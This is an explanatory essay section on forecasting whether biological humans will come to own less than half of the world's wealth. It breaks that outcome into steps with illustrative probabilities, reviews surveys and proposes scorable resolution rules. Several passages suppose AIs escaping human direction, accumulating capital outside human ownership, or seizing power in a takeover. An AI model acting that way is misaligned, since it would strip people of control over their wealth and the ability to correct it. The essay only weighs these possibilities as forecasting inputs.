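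## How much confidence the forecast deserves and how to test it

Historical evidence is mixed on whether people who no longer work can keep their property, and this is only one of the questions a forecaster has to judge. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The same is true of the odds that biological humans will end up owning less than half of the world's wealth. But a forecaster can split the claim into steps, estimate the probability of each, and see which ones affect the forecast most.

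### Four steps

If the share falls lawfully, four things have to happen by the forecast's date, which here is 2100. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI does most of the work people are now paid for | 70% |
| AIs, or entities without human owners, come to hold capital | 50% |
| Their wealth grows faster than human wealth until it is larger | 60% |
| No policy reverses the trend | 60% |

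Multiplied together, these give about 13%.

Opinions on the first step vary widely. Barnett and colleagues call the automation of all human labour inevitable. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts other views into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. In spring 2026, expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as human professionals on 83% of a set of office tasks. At about the same time, the best AI tested completed only 4% of a set of freelance projects that take people several days. Stronger models have come out since, so both results are probably out of date.

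The patient camp's view is compatible with 70% by 2100, because several decades of slow change would still leave time for the first step. The excited camp's view is incompatible with that estimate and has some historical support, since 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a transcript of Patel's interview with Trammell and Imas, also calls it incredibly surprising that wages still make up about 60% of income after all the automation since the Industrial Revolution.

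The second step has the least precedent. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett predicted that AIs with their own goals would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. Several American states have already banned AI personhood. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that there is little economic incentive to build AIs that act independently, because companies prefer AIs that do what people want. But it predicts that some AIs will eventually escape human direction, so the second step is more likely over a long period than a short one.

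The third step depends partly on how much people spend. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses Federal Reserve estimates that the top fifth of American earners spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Because the rich own most of the shares, an extra dollar of wealth from AI raises spending by only about 1.6 cents. Suppose people spent 1.6% of their wealth each year, and AIs earned the same return and spent nothing. If AIs started with 1% of all wealth, they would need about 287 years to own half. People would probably spend more if their returns were much higher than today's, but the example suggests AIs would need higher returns than people, or earnings from work, to overtake humans by 2100.

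For the fourth step, Growiec and colleagues expect the ownership of AI services to be more concentrated than that of other capital, which is already more concentrated than human skills. A few owners could hold most of the AI, whereas each person has only one brain. This concentration could make a reversal easier, because few voters would lose from it, or harder, because those few would have the money to lobby heavily. In the same April 2024 entry, Barnett wrote that societies tend to regulate new technologies too heavily. If he is right, governments may well stop AIs from accumulating wealth, which would count against his forecast.

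### Steps that go together

The 13% is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step separately, which can cause a large error. Suppose governments are equally likely to be permissive or restrictive towards AI-run businesses. The chances of the last three steps might then be as follows.

| | Permissive | Restrictive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
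| AIs or ownerless entities hold capital | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Their wealth overtakes human wealth | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| No policy reverses it | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| All three | 73% | 1% | 37% |

The averages in the first three rows are the same as before. The true chance of all three steps is 37%, rather than the 18% from multiplying the averages, because a world that lets AIs own capital is also likely to let them keep it. Multiplying by the 70% chance of the first step gives 26% instead of 13%. A careful forecaster would give the third step an 84% chance once AIs hold capital, and the fourth an 88% chance once they have overtaken humans.

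Dependence between the steps could also lower the total. People might react against AIs growing rich, in which case the third step would make the fourth less likely. If this cut the chance of no reversal from 60% to 30%, the original 13% would drop to about 6%.

A takeover could bypass all four steps, because AIs that seized power wouldn't need to have replaced most workers first or to own anything in law. If T is the chance that a takeover comes first, and L is the chance of a lawful decline if it doesn't, the total is

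T + (1 − T) × L

With T at 10% and L at 26%, the total is 33%. Emulations are another route, because people might leave them their fortunes even in a country that barred all other AIs from owning property.

### How the date changes the answer

Suppose AIs first hold 0.01% of the world's wealth in 2035. For them to own half by 2050, their wealth would have to grow 61 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. The gap would have to be 14 points for them to own half by 2100, and less than 6 points by 2200.

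The next table applies the same method to all three dates. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened, and all the probabilities are again invented.

| | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most paid work | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| AIs or ownerless entities hold capital | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Their wealth overtakes human wealth | 10% | 84% | 95% |
| No policy reverses it | 88% | 88% | 85% |
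| **Lawful decline, if no takeover comes first** | **1%** | **26%** | **58%** |
| Takeover comes first | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| **Humans own less than half** | **6%** | **33%** | **64%** |

With these numbers, takeover accounts for almost nine-tenths of the probability that humans will own a minority of the world's wealth by 2050, but less than a quarter of the probability for 2200. Someone who confidently predicts a human minority share by 2050 is therefore mostly predicting a takeover. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* describes a peaceful decline that would likely take many decades or even centuries.

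A probability of about a third for 2100 seems defensible. If AI-owned wealth kept growing even slightly faster than human-owned wealth, humans would eventually hold a small share, so the forecast deserves to be taken seriously. But AIs own nothing today, the law mostly prevents them from owning property, and people have decades to respond.

Others could reasonably give very different numbers. Zvi expects AIs that can own property to end up with all the capital, which would put the last two steps near 100% and the chance of a lawful decline by 2100 at about 35%. Someone who trusts governments everywhere to keep AIs from owning property might put the second step at 10%, which would reduce that chance to about 5%. The second step affects the result most, but forecasters have said less about it than about the other steps.

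### What forecasters have said

Barnett thinks biological humans are very unlikely to remain dominant by almost any measure. He gives no numerical probability or date, so nobody could score the prediction.

His estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years comes from an online comment he wrote in 2023 or 2024. He added that a takeover might be much more likely in the very long run. One reader asked whether he meant calendar years or years as fast-thinking AIs would experience them. His April 2024 entry makes a similar argument without a number, and he doesn't seem to have published an update. In a February 2026 survey about existential risk, the median estimate among 59 respondents was higher, at a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

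In another online discussion with Barnett, a commenter proposed asking forecasters how much wealth AIs themselves will own at different dates. The commenter guessed it would be either about 0%, as with most past automation, or about 100%, after a takeover, though it wasn't clear what a market would mean in that case.

The growth equation gives this guess some support, because the share stops moving only at 0%, at 100% or when both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. But the share could stay between 0% and 100% for a long time. If the growth rates differ by 20 percentage points, the human-owned share takes 22 years to fall from 90% to 10%, and if they differ by 3 points, it takes about 146 years. The fall could also stop partway if humans still earn wages.

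If the commenter is right, a single best guess for the share would be misleading. A forecaster who saw a 70% chance of humans owning everything and a 30% chance of them owning nothing would expect an average share of 70%, which would be wrong in both cases. A better question would be how likely the share is to fall below a stated level.

No survey of experts appears to have asked what share of the economy humans will own. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid", meaning that AIs could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks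 faster than people. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States.

| Question | Recent figure | 2050 | 2050, if progress is rapid | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | Labour |
| Workers' share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | Labour |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | Ownership, but only among people |

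The wealth question is the closest to the forecast, but it is about how wealth is divided among households. Even if AIs owned half of all American capital, the richest tenth of households could still hold 80% of household wealth.

The other two questions are relevant to the first step. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists expected workers to receive 45% of income in 2050, and the AI specialists expected 40%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the economists about work, expecting 54.6% of adults to be in the labour force in that case. None of these medians is close to a world without wages. The organisers asked people to double-check any labour-share forecast below 25%, which might have discouraged extreme answers, although nobody had to change their forecast.

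The survey also asked about six policies, including retraining and a universal basic income. Retraining had the most support among economists, at 72%. But none of the six would give citizens capital or restrict what AIs can own, so the answers are weak evidence about the fourth step.

In the working paper, the researchers found that economists disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about how capable it would become. More capable AI systems might therefore do little to resolve this disagreement.

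### Who owns AI now

Biological humans own effectively all of the world's wealth by any current count. American workers' share of income fell from 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026 to a record low in the second, but the rest of the income still went to human owners of capital.

The consultancy Oxford Economics estimates that AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7% (Pringle, 2026, *Get used to the K-shaped economy*). The gains go mainly to people who were already rich. Federal Reserve data in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* show that in the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of households still held about half of all shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half of households held 1.1%.

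For example, the owners of Anthropic, which makes Claude, include its founders, its employees and outside investors such as Amazon and Google. Millions of ordinary savers in turn own shares of Amazon and Google through pension and index funds.

Claude owns none of Anthropic. However much work it does, the profits belong to the shareholders. Control is partly separate from ownership, because Anthropic set up a trust whose human members can choose some of its directors but have no claim on its profits.

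### A question that forecasters could be scored on

A usable question needs a date, a threshold and a data source. One question could be whether biological humans will own less than 99% of the world's net wealth on 31 December 2050, and another could use a threshold of 50% in 2100. The 99% threshold is more useful for the earlier date because crossing it could show the start of a decline.

The answer would be the latest estimate available at the end of 2052 from the World Inequality Database, which the World Inequality Lab runs. If the database still had no category for AI-owned wealth, three wealth statisticians would make an estimate from national balance sheets and ownership registers, following these rules.

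| Holding | Counts as human-owned if |
|---|---|
| Company shares | a living person at the end of the ownership chain has a legal right to the profits |
| Firms that own each other | they have human shareholders outside the loop |
| Trusts and foundations | living people are the beneficiaries, or human trustees decide how to spend the money |
| Public property | human officials control it in law |
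| Property that a person holds on behalf of an AI | never |
| Property of people with brain implants | always |
| Property of emulated people | never, though the statisticians also publish a total that includes it |

If AIs had overthrown the legal system, the statisticians would count whoever could keep others from using an asset as its owner. If no humans were left, the forecast would be judged correct.

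The answer to the question could still be misleading. Suppose AI managers ran every large company, reinvested all the profits and ignored shareholders' votes. The answer would be no, because people would still have a legal right to the profits, even if they never received any.

A yes could be equally misleading. If large foundations replaced their human trustees with AIs, their wealth would immediately stop counting as human-owned, even if the foundations kept funding the same hospitals. The same would happen if enough very rich people left their estates to emulations.

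Market prices could also decide the result. Suppose AIs owned 2% of the world's wealth, all of it in technology shares that humans didn't hold. If those shares lost 60% of their value in December 2050, the AIs' part would drop to about 0.8%, and the answer would change from yes to no even though the AIs still owned the same companies.

Someone who correctly predicted a takeover might never get credit for it, because there might be no statisticians left to publish the answer and nobody to pay a bet. Forecasters who care about their scores therefore have little reason to give takeover its full weight. A correct yes on whether the human share fell also wouldn't show whether people were living in peace, so the organisers should also ask whether courts still worked and whether people could reverse the change.

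### Early signs

Forecasters can start testing the forecast before 2050. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* proposes watching whether AI keeps failing at some seemingly simple tasks, whether institutions slow its adoption, and whether AI can automate innovation. As an early sign of automation, Tawil's survey of the labour debate cites Stanford researchers who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. These signs bear mainly on the first step.

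A more direct sign of very fast growth would be capital that reproduces without labour. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One possible measure is the labour content of new machines, which includes the work that went into their parts. Let w be the fraction of a machine's price that its maker pays in wages, and m the fraction spent on parts, energy and replacing worn-out equipment. If suppliers have the same cost structure, the total labour content ℓ satisfies

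ℓ = w + mℓ, so ℓ = w/(1 − m)

If w is 20% and m is 50%, wages make up 40% of the machine's price. If w fell to 2% throughout the supply chain, they would make up only 4%. If a single factory dismissed all its workers while its suppliers kept theirs, wages would still make up 20% of the price of its machines. People who read about a factory without workers could therefore wrongly conclude that machines were reproducing on their own.

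Even a labour content of zero wouldn't show who owned the machines. For that, forecasters would have to watch laws, registers and dividends.

| What to watch | Raises confidence in a decline | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | A large economy allows companies without human shareholders | Major economies agree to forbid them |
| Ownership registers | Assets with no living beneficiary grow faster than total wealth | Such assets stay close to zero |
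| Dividends | AI-run firms reinvest everything and shareholders can't stop them | Shareholders regularly force firms to pay out |
| Public policy | Citizens sell their shares in AI firms to pay for living costs | Citizens receive shares they can't sell |
| Machine production | Labour content falls towards zero | Suppliers keep needing workers |

Some of these signs deserve much more weight than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 33% chance that humans will own less than half of all wealth by 2100. Suppose also that the chance of a large economy passing a law by 2035 to allow companies without human shareholders is 80% if human ownership is going to fall that far, and 30% if it isn't. Seeing such a law pass should raise the forecaster's estimate to 57%, and seeing none by 2035 should lower it to about 12%.

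A further fall in the labour share would be weaker evidence, because it could easily happen while humans kept all the capital. If the labour share has a 95% chance of falling when a decline in the human-owned share is coming, and an 80% chance when it isn't, seeing it fall should raise the estimated probability of that decline only from 33% to 37%.
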